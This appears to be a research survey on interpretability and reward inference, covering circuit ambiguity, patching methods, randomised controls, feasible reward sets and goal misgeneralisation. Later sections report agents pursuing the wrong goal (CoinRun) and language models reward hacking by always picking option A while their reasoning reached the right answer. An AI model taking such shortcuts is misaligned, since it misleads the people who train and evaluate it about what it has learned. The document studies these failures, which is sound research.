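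The example illustrates a general result. Let Z(Q) be the set of explanations that correctly predict the outcome of every experiment in a set Q. If Q′ contains all of Q and more, then Z(Q′) is contained in Z(Q). Adding an experiment therefore never enlarges the set of exact fits, and it leaves the set unchanged if the remaining explanations all make the same correct prediction. This result covers only exact fits. When every candidate makes some errors, as circuits in language models do, a new experiment can make a previously worse candidate the best one.

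*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the example to distinguish two sources of ambiguity. Underspecification means that the data are not enough to tell several models apart, as when different sparse autoencoders reconstruct the same activations equally well. Researchers can reduce it by restricting which explanations they accept, for instance by allowing only simple classifiers. Overdetermination means that the network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient for the behaviour. Restricting the explanations doesn't help with overdetermination, as the tie between A and B shows, so researchers need richer interventions. Some methods need both remedies. Causal abstraction, for example, already uses rich interventions, but almost any algorithm still fits if the alignment maps are unrestricted.

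### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues classify claims about networks using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question. Their example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests unless someone uses a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the refusal.

| Level | Question | What an answer supports | What it doesn't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Do the activations in this layer predict refusal? | Refusal can be read from this layer | The model represents or computes refusal there |
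| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On a prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change would have produced a refusal? | This change would have produced a refusal in this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

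A correlation between a layer's activations and refusals is weak evidence that the layer causes them, because something earlier in the network may cause both. For example, an earlier layer might detect violent words and affect the later layer and the answer separately. Changing the later layer directly tests for this. If refusals become more common, the layer can cause them, but the model may normally produce them another way. The same applies to steering, in which researchers add a fixed direction to the activations. A direction that reliably produces refusals is useful for controlling the model, but it may mix several concepts.

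Counterfactual questions are in some respects easier to answer for networks than for people, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. The hard part is deciding what else to hold fixed. When X is 1 in the two-pathway network, setting A to 0 doesn't change the output, because B still carries the signal. But if B is held at 0, setting A to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0. Both results are correct, so whether A was necessary for the output has no definite answer until someone specifies what happens to B.

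In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take about half to mean more than the evidence supported. In a typical case, researchers report a patching result by writing that a component "encodes" a concept. The study assigned verbs to levels, but researchers may use those verbs loosely, so the figure is better evidence of ambiguous wording than of mistaken findings.

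### Testing every subset of 12 neurons

The company Goodfire reported that removing 18 neurons from a large Qwen model made it answer "Simba" instead of "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. That result shows that the group matters, but not whether all 18 neurons do or whether removing others could have had the same effect. Yavuz examined both issues in a small single-author study, which selected 12 influential neurons for each question put to a model and tested all 4,096 subsets of them.

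In the first experiment, a small Qwen model answered questions that each offered two possible capitals. Zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the right answer's lead by 27%, but swapping in their values from other questions changed almost nothing. Zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect, the selected neurons' individual effects added up almost exactly to the group's effect, and zeroing the group had a similar effect on new questions. Without the swaps, many researchers would have taken the zeroing results as good evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

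*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) helps explain why zeroing and swapping gave such different results. Suppose a component has activation a on the tested input and a′ on another, and affects the output with weight β. Ablating the component changes the output by −βa, while patching in a′ changes it by β(a′ − a). Ablation therefore measures the activation's level, whereas patching measures how much it differs between inputs. In the Qwen model, the neurons' activations had a typical size of 2.53 but usually varied by only 0.12 between questions, so zeroing them was about 20 times as large a change as a typical swap. The comparison with random neurons couldn't reveal this problem because it also set activations to zero.

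The second experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone, which asks for the main character. An answer counted as flipped if the model then scored Simba above Scar.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions flipped by patching all 12 neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
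| Flipped questions with two separate subsets that each flip the answer | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Smallest subset that flips the *Lion King* answer | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | 7 neurons |

Patching 12 random neurons never flipped an answer. The full group was rarely necessary, and for some questions a single neuron was enough. But part of the effect may be general disruption, because patching in activations from unrelated two-step questions also typically cut the right answer's lead by 85% to 92%.

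Two separate subsets of neurons that each flip the answer may be parts of a single influence rather than two mechanisms. The neurons' effects roughly add up, so each part may be large enough to change the outcome. This would also explain why such subsets were more common when the right answer had led by a small margin, since a small lead takes less to overturn and more subsets can do it. Among flipped questions, 13 of 15 had separate subsets that each flip the answer where the lead was less than 4 points, compared with 4 of 13 where it was larger. The pattern is tentative because Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data, and the same questions recur across the models.

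### Random networks as a control

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested. Methods for explaining neural networks can also produce false findings, and researchers can check for this by applying the same method to networks with random weights.

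If the method scores T on the trained network, and k of B random networks score at least as well, the p-value is

p = (1 + k)/(B + 1).

Twenty random networks can be enough for a test at the conventional 0.05 level, because p is 1/21, or just under 0.05, if none of them matches.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports such tests for probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from activations. Probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones using any layer of BERT, with accuracy well above chance. Yet no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomly initialised versions of the model. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, only the middle layers beat their random counterparts significantly. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the numbers that represent each word,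 and random layers preserve a good deal of it.

The choice of what to randomise therefore matters. To test whether Pythia-160M represents geography, the researchers kept its word representations and randomised only the layers above them. The word representations alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in places' latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers slightly increased it. By the final layers, the gap between the trained and random layers was clear enough to attribute to training, but much smaller than the gap between the trained layers and guessing.

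Sparse autoencoders often do badly on similar checks. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that several common scores don't reliably separate autoencoders trained on real models from those trained on random ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues instead kept the real model but constrained parts of the autoencoder to random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. In artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs found only 7% to 9% of the features, despite accounting for about 71% of the variation.

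Passing a randomised control shows that a finding depends on what the network learned, but several incompatible explanations of the same trained network could all pass by doing better than explanations of random networks.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

For circuits, researchers can also compare a candidate with other parts of the same network. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideal properties of a circuit into statistical tests:

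- **Equivalence:** on a random example, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the remaining network's performance should carry no information about the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing edges from irrelevant paths added at random.

Two circuits that researchers had built into networks passed all three tests. Four others were discovered in trained transformers. In very small models, a circuit for repeating earlier text passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. In GPT-2 small, the hand-found circuit for the indirect-object task and a circuit for choosing a year later than a given one failed every test. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the indirect-object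 circuit's edges and 50% of the year circuit's with little effect on how well the circuits matched the model.

A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they find no evidence against it. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often these tests miss a real difference, so a failure is more informative than a pass.

The GPT-2 circuits did much better against random circuits. Both reproduced the model's performance more closely than random circuits with 90% as many edges as the whole model. Removing any of the four discovered circuits also did more damage than removing the same number of random edges from elsewhere in the network. But when the researchers replaced the removed activations with activations from similar prompts, removing either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This effect disappeared when they used zeros instead, and they concluded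 that damage from removal isn't enough to judge a circuit.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports a stricter comparison, in which the random set has the same mix of attention heads and MLP blocks as the circuit. Removing most circuits still did more damage than removing the random set. But removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit with one discovery method, and by 5.4 points more with another. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while circuits that the first method found for different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so the method affected the circuit more than the task did.

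Newer methods provide mathematical guarantees. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a way to keep a circuit the same after limited changes to the examples used to find it, partly by leaving uncertain components undecided. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents guarantees that hold across continuous ranges of inputs and replacement values, and guarantees that a circuit is minimal. These methods improve on testing a sample of prompts, but they don't remove the ambiguity. In the two-pathway network, a method that always returned A alone would be stable, and its circuit would be minimal and correct on every input.

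### Which interventions to try

The experiments that will separate the candidates are obvious in the two-pathway network but not in a large one. Researchers can't try every combination of components in a large network, since even 100 components have more than 10³⁰ subsets. They also have to choose the replacement values, the measure of success and the prompts for comparison, and *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) points out that they often leave these choices implicit.

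Most studies patch one component at a time. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, work out what this can miss. Suppose that component A feeds component B, that B normally takes the same value as A, and that both are 0 in the original run. Write a and b for their values. One hypothesis puts the output at a + b, and the other at

a + b + a(b − a).

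If we patch A to 1, B also becomes 1, and both hypotheses predict an output of 2. If we patch B to 1 and leave A at 0, both predict 1. The extra term is zero whenever we patch only one component, because patching A alone keeps b equal to a, and patching B alone keeps a at 0. We have to control both components to detect the term. If we set A to 1 and hold B at 0, the first hypothesis predicts 1 and the second predicts 0.

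Patching one component at a time misses a larger share of the differences between hypotheses as the number of components grows. Kadu and colleagues consider hypotheses in which the output is a polynomial of degree three or less and the components affect one another linearly. For these hypotheses, the method can't detect 30% of the independent ways they can differ when there are two components, and 71% when there are five.

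Real networks are less regular. In GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, single patches always detected some of this kind of difference, but often only weakly. In 171 of 185 runs, the interaction that the researchers expected single patches to miss showed up more than ten times as strongly, in mean-square terms, when they patched both components than when they patched only one.

Kadu and colleagues tested whether such an interaction occurs in the indirect-object circuit. They changed a head that marks which name to avoid and measured whether a fixed change to a name-mover head still had the same effect. In the median run, the effect changed by only 2.6% of its typical size, and a replication with 24 new prompts also found small changes. The researchers treat the result as exploratory, but it suggests that measurements of single heads are reliable for at least this part of the circuit.

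### Activations that never occur naturally

A richer set of interventions also gives more ways to put a network in a state it never reaches on its own. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that swapping coordinates can produce points outside the natural region for almost any shape of region. They also found that three common intervention methods produce unnatural activations in practice.

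This is often harmless, because later layers may ignore the unnatural part. But the unnatural part can also produce the right answer through a mechanism the network doesn't use on natural inputs. In one of their examples, a network has three hidden units and answers "A" when their sum is positive. Natural examples of class A activate either the first unit or the second, and natural examples of class B activate none. The researchers add the average difference between the two classes to each of two class B examples. In one, the first unit becomes active, as it does for some natural members of class A. In the other, only the third unit becomes active, which never happens on natural inputs. The network answers "A" both times, so the two interventions look equally successful to someone who checks only its answers.

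Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism. They added hidden pathways to four language models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so they didn't change the models' normal answers. Switching them off after an intervention showed whether its success had depended on them.

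One check is to measure how far the patched activation lies from natural ones. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two such distance measures did worse than chance in every model at identifying successful interventions that depended on hidden pathways. When one of these was paired with a success that didn't depend on hidden pathways, the measures ranked it as the more unnatural of the two only 21% to 46% of the time.

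Liu and Chen did better by looking at later layers. Their method keeps each later neuron within the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. When the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges, the measure ranked bad successes above good ones 82% to 100% of the time. When every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unnatural, the figure fell to between 39% and 70% in the three larger models. A more elaborate version improved some of these results but wasn't reliable on every task.

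Methods that search for an effective intervention are especially vulnerable to hidden pathways. When Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on models with the more visible kinds of hidden pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes on the "he" or "she" task depended mainly on those pathways. The search optimises for the right output, which a hidden pathway can produce just as well as the model's usual mechanism.

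The same problem seems rare in some unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did for one grammatical task when the researchers barred the search from the directions that normally carry the signal. The true figures could be higher because the check can miss unnatural combinations of ordinary activations.

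## Keeping every hypothesis that fits

An observer can keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence and act only on what those hypotheses have in common. For example, an agent that always takes the left door may like the left room or dislike the right one. Both hypotheses predict that it will take the left door again, so someone who needs only that prediction doesn't have to choose between them.

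### Feasible reward sets

The feasible reward set contains every reward function under which the observed behaviour is optimal. To compute it, let d(s, a) be the discounted share of time that the demonstrator spends in state s taking action a. Its return, multiplied by 1 − γ, is then Σ r(s, a) d(s, a). Next, look for numbers v(s) that satisfy

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

for every state and action. No policy can earn more than v(s) starting from s. If the demonstrator's return equals the average of v over the starting states, no policy can beat it, so r belongs in the set. These conditions are linear in r and v, so a standard linear program can search the set.

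*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh et al., 2026) extends the method to several imperfect demonstrators. Each has an upper bound on how far its return falls short of the best possible, and the set contains only the reward functions that satisfy every bound. The rewards must be nonnegative and sum to 1, which gives the bounds a fixed scale.

For example, let x and y be the scores for the left and right rooms, with x + y = 1. One demonstrator goes left three times in four and loses at most 0.1 per choice on average, compared with always choosing the better room. If the left room is better, the demonstrator loses a quarter of x − y on average, so x − y is at most 0.4. If the right room is better, it loses three quarters of y − x, so y − x is at most about 0.13. Another demonstrator always goes left and loses at most 0.05, so y − x is at most 0.05.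 Together, the two demonstrators limit x − y to between −0.05 and 0.4, a narrower range than either gives alone, even though neither has to be optimal.

Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set, but it can't remove the constant reward, so Kim and colleagues still need a rule for choosing one reward from it. They choose the reward that most favours the average demonstrator over a baseline, such as an agent that acts at random. This rule resembles Ng and Russell's margin criterion, and it assumes the baseline is much worse.

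The test used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, and the knowledge that demonstrators could lack was the correct moves at the portals. The table shows how far the truly best policy falls short of optimal under the inferred reward.

| What the demonstrators know | Method | Shortfall with 1 demonstrator | Shortfall with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
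| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a different single portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The lower half of the table is more striking, because no demonstrator there comes close to the best policy. The maximum-entropy method pools the data and assigns high reward to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes. The feasible-set method requires only that no demonstrator do worse than its bound allows. Kim and colleagues prove that if, for every badly wrong reward, some demonstrator's bound is tight enough to exclude it, the true best policy is nearly optimal under every reward that remains.

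In another experiment, a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, learned to score answers to arithmetic problems that require calls to five tools. Each demonstrator used one tool correctly and made dummy calls to the other four. The model scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one in 63.7% of cases with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3%, below the 50% that a constant score would get.

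Both tests used artificial demonstrators. With real demonstrators, someone has to supply the bounds, and a bound that is too strict can exclude the true reward. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while watching performance on validation data.

### How far apart two rewards are

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) shows that training an agent on one reward from a set and watching it doesn't reliably show whether the differences between the rewards matter. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

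Comparing the rewards number by number doesn't work either. Doubling a reward changes many numbers but no choices, while a tiny reward and its negative are almost equal and rank all policies in opposite orders. Gleave and colleagues' measure, EPIC, first removes any shaping by replacing R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E averages over states S and S′ and actions A drawn independently. Raising the potential of s lowers R(s, a, s′) and the average of R(s, A, S′) equally, so the two changes cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen sample of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

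A small distance limits the regret, under reward R₁, of following the best policy for R₂. Gleave and colleagues prove that it is at most

16K‖R₁‖ × distance / (1 − γ),

where ‖R₁‖ is the overall size of the reward. K is large if the two best policies often make transitions that were rare in the sample. The bound also holds when the transition probabilities change, as long as the sample covers the new transitions. But it can be very loose. With a uniform sample in a grid of 100 squares and four moves, K could be as high as 40,000, and if γ is 0.9 the number multiplying ‖R₁‖ and the distance is then 6.4 million. The bound does establish that regret vanishes as the distance goes to zero.

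Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that ‖R₁‖ is the wrong yardstick. A reward with huge shaping terms has a huge size, even if the best and worst policies earn almost the same. Their own family of distances also removes S′-redistribution, which requires the environment's transition probabilities. One version fixes any policy, computes its value V(s) under the reward, and replaces the reward for each action with the average of

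R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)

over the states the action may lead to. It then rescales the result to length 1 and measures the distance.

This works as intended on the two-state example. With a policy that picks actions at random, all three rewards in the original table become the same reward, which gives 0.69 to the action the agent usually takes and −0.69 to the other, so the distances between them are zero. If "move" in A leads back to A, the distance between the first two rewards rises to about 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of zero means that two rewards rank all policies identically in one particular environment, and the distance may not be zero in another.

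The guarantee is stronger than EPIC's within that environment. If policy π₂ scores at least as high as π₁ under R₂, then switching from π₁ to π₂ lowers the score under R₁ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance times the gap between the highest and lowest scores any policy gets under R₁. Some such switch always lowers the score by at least a smaller fixed multiple of the same quantity. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. In 49,152 comparisons of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.856 for this distance and 0.778 for EPIC.

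In large environments, researchers have to estimate the distance from samples, and the estimate can be too high. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the true distance is zero. The estimates still ranked the alternatives correctly.

An observer who doesn't know the true reward can still measure the greatest distance between any two rewards in a feasible set, and this distance bounds the loss from choosing the wrong one. The bound is weak if the set contains both the constant reward and a reward under which policies differ in value, because two such rewards are always 0.5 apart on the scale from 0 to 1.

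### Priors that data can't overrule

Bayesian IRL keeps many rewards but gives them different weights. It multiplies each reward's prior probability by the probability of the demonstrations under that reward, then rescales the results to get the posterior. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the posterior helps people find policies that are robust to the remaining uncertainty and decide what further data to gather.

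As with the simplicity prior, data can't change the relative weights of rewards in the same equivalence class. If the observer initially thinks the corridor agent is twice as likely to like the left room as to dislike the right one, the odds are still two to one after a thousand left turns. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that shaping causes the same ambiguity in economists' models of choice.

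The best action can therefore depend on the prior. Suppose a machine can carry the agent into the left room, which subtracts 0.6 points, or leave it in the corridor, which scores 0. If the left room is worth one point to the agent, carrying it there scores 0.4. If the agent only dislikes the right room, carrying it scores −0.6. At odds of two to one in favor of the first hypothesis, carrying the agent scores about 0.07 on average, so the machine should carry it. At even odds, the average is −0.1, so the machine should leave the agent in the corridor.

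*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) contrasts this averaging with minimising the worst-case loss, which needs no prior. Carrying the agent risks a loss of 0.6 compared with the better option, and leaving it risks 0.4, so a machine following this rule leaves it. But the decision depends on which rewards are in the set. An agent that prefers the left room by three points would also have gone left every time. If the set includes that reward, leaving the agent risks a loss of 2.4, so the machine carries it instead.

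### Predicting choices under new conditions

Even an observer who knows what an agent is trying to maximise may be unable to predict its choices, because the observer is still uncertain about the agent's beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much past behaviour reveals in this case. They assume the agent acts as if it had an internal causal model and chose the action with the highest expected utility under that model. They also assume the agent is grounded, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of each action in the environment where people observed it.

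In their main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Five hidden types of patient are equally common, and each patient's blood pressure is either 0 or 1. The AI now has to treat patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1. The table gives two models the AI might have. Each pair lists the outcome of treatment 0, then treatment 1, where 1 is a good outcome.

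| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Usual outcomes (both models) | Pressure fixed at 1: first model | Pressure fixed at 1: second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Good outcomes | | 40%, 60% | 20%, 80% | 80%, 40% |

The two models make the same predictions about everything observed so far, but an AI using the first would choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and an AI using the second would choose treatment 0.

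The data still narrow the range. The new drug makes no difference to types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure is already 1. These two types make up 40% of patients. Treatment 1 works for both types, while treatment 0 works for only one. Nothing is known about the other 60% of patients. So treatment 1 must succeed in 40% to 100% of cases, and treatment 0 in 20% to 80%. The AI's expected advantage from treatment 1 lies between 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Since this range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either choice.

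They could if the new conditions were more familiar. Suppose 80% of patients already had a blood pressure of 1, and that treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half of them. Treatment 1 would then succeed in at least 80% of all cases and treatment 0 in at most 60%, so a grounded AI would certainly choose treatment 1.

Bellot and colleagues prove that such bounds are the tightest possible when the change fixes variables at known values. Observing the agent in more environments can tighten them. If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, past behaviour rules out nothing. Past behaviour also can't show whether the AI believes its decisions are fair, because any behaviour is compatible with that belief. Fair here means that a patient would have had the same expected outcome if they had belonged to another group.

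The bounds rely on the observer knowing the agent's utility. If the AI instead pursues its own idea of health, under which at least 90% of the measured good outcomes count as good, the lower limit on the advantage of treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the relation between the AI's idea of health and the measured outcome is unknown, the limit falls to −1, the lowest possible value, and the data provide no information about the choice.

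### Sets of explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends the same approach for explanations of networks. Researchers would state which experiments an explanation should predict, which explanations they allow, and how they measure errors. If several explanations do equally well, the researchers would report all of them, or in practice a confidence set that allows for limited data. For the network with two redundant components, A and B, the usual ablation test would return three circuits: A alone, B alone, and both.

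Reporting every explanation that fits makes assumptions easier to see. Someone who considers only three candidate algorithms may end up with one partly because the list was short. The paper also recommends reporting how large the best explanation's errors are, because every candidate may be poor. A Bayesian version would compute a posterior distribution over explanations, which would stay spread across equivalent ones as it does across equivalent rewards.

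Complete sets are hard to produce and use, since even Méloux and colleagues' small XOR networks had tens of thousands of interpretations. Repeating a search with different prompts and random seeds is feasible, but it only samples the explanations that the search tends to find.

### Explanations as tools

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares the pragmatic view that an explanation is a simplified model people use to predict and control a system. Different purposes require different explanations, so no single explanation is correct. Once researchers have fixed the purpose, however, which explanation serves it best is a factual question. Joshi and colleagues discuss a version of this view that Nanda and colleagues proposed in 2025, in which researchers judge methods by their success on measurable tasks that stand in for the ultimate goal.

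This view makes many disputes unnecessary. An engineer who can reliably change an answer by patching a direction may not care whether the intact model uses that direction. Joshi and colleagues object that the engineer can't tell from success on the stand-in task when the method will stop working. Edits to a model's knowledge can fail when someone rephrases the question, and steering can have the wrong strength on unfamiliar prompts. Success on one task supports success on another only if it rules out explanations that would work for the first and fail for the second, so the problem of equivalent hypotheses returns.

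Engineers should test the method on the task they care about when they can, as a pragmatist might argue, but this advice doesn't help with rare emergencies or conditions nobody has foreseen.

The acceptable amount of ambiguity also depends on the use. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no classifier can work with any invertible linear mixture of the features, because it can undo the mixing. Steering needs the right subspace, while editing a particular fact needs the individual feature. If sparse autoencoders find the same plane but different directions within it, their features may be good enough for steering but not for editing.

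### Decisions that every hypothesis supports

A decision is safe if it is best, or close enough to best, under every hypothesis in the set. Rewards that share the same best policies can still rank other policies differently, which matters when choosing between imperfect policies. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in an environment the same way if and only if they differ only by shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. The policy of a Boltzmann-rational agent with known noise determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution, so any reward that fits it can be used to compare two imperfect policies in the same environment.

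If a perfect agent always goes to A, we can infer that A is best, but not whether B or C is the better fallback. Copying the agent is also safe in the original environment. Training a new agent on an arbitrary reward function that fits the behaviour could produce any behaviour, because a constant reward also fits and makes every behaviour optimal. If the environment or the discount rate changes, even copying the original agent can be a mistake.

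Someone who wants to disable a behaviour in the network with components A and B can remove both, because this works under all three candidate circuits. Removing only A is unsafe, since the behaviour will survive if the circuit uses B alone. Removing both is the cautious option, but it may damage other abilities that depend on the same components. No cautious option exists for someone who wants to know which circuit the network uses or which reward an agent pursues, because the hypotheses differ on that question.

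## What behaviour can show about a model's goal

Rewarding an agent for something during training doesn't guarantee that it will pursue that thing elsewhere. If two goals call for the same actions throughout training, an agent that learns either one earns the full reward. Its developers can't tell from its training behaviour which goal it has learned, and may find out only when it faces a situation where the two goals call for different actions.

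### Goals that agree during training

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only thing that earns any. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so heading for the coin and heading for the end produced the same behaviour. When the researchers placed the coin at random in new levels, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

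This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The reward in CoinRun matched the intended goal, because the agent was rewarded only for getting the coin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from goal misspecification, in which the goal that people give a model is an imperfect substitute for the one they intend.

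The failure may not show in an agent's score. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, presumably because the coin often lay in its path. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava. However, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than would be expected of an agent that couldn't see it, so the coin may have had some influence.

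At least three goals fit the agent's behaviour in training: getting the coin, reaching the wall and moving right. Relocating the coin provides evidence against the first but doesn't distinguish between the other two, so the researchers also made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and a coin's presence made no discernible difference to its estimates. The agent's actions and its value estimates therefore suggest different goals.

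In another game, an agent was rewarded for finding a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward never separated colour from shape, so it is consistent with either choice, and the agent's preference for colour must come from the network's design and the way it learns. In a third game, an agent earned points for using keys to open chests, and keys were scarce during training. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although it needed only half.

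More varied training can help. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them everywhere. But in a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, agents kept relying on its location until the researchers varied that location over quite a large area. More generally, a lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that training that is ambiguous between two substantially different goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in new conditions, though it doesn't establish how often this will happen.

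### Language models that always answer A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, ran a comparable experiment on language models. They turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and rewarded models for correct answers. In one version, the correct answer was always option A, so solving the problem and just picking A earned the same reward. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the options shuffled. Qwen2.5-1.5B picked A about 99% of the time and got about 26% of the questions right, close to guessing. After training with shuffled options, the same model picked A 33% of the time and got 67% right. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly did not take the shortcut, so the same ambiguous reward led to different behaviour in different models.

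As in CoinRun, the underlying ability often survived. The models wrote out their reasoning before choosing an option. A second language model judged that in 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers, the reasoning supported the correct answer but the chosen option was wrong. After training with shuffled options, the figure was 6%. A check that looked only for the correct number in the reasoning gave 19% and zero. The two measures differ on the size of the effect, but both show that the model could solve many of the problems it got wrong.

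The shortcut also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about topics such as biology and management, Qwen2.5-1.5B picked A 77% of the time, up from 27%. Further training with shuffled maths options only partly reversed the bias, and two of the three copies still picked A on about 84% of the non-maths questions.

Always picking A looks more like the corridor agent's habit of turning left than like a goal. Language models that act over many steps can behave in ways that look more like pursuing a misplaced goal. For example, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that an agent picked up a useless key in 17% of its runs.

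### Inferring the reward behind a model's training

Other researchers have used IRL to infer the reward that a language model was trained on. Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict people's judgements and the chatbot learns to produce text that the reward model scores highly. In three studies led by Imperial College London, researchers replaced human judgements with a known reward so that they could check their results. The known reward was usually the score of a classifier that detects toxic text.

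Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (*Insights from the Inverse*, 2024) compared the outputs of small Pythia models before and after training to reduce toxicity. They looked for a weighted sum of a model's internal features that scored non-toxic text above toxic text by a margin. The rewards they inferred classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for a model with 70 million parameters and 89% for one with 410 million. When they used the inferred reward to train a fresh copy of the smaller model, its rate of toxic outputs fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward. The same test on the larger model is less informative, because even the original reward lowered its rate only from 23.7% to 22.2%.

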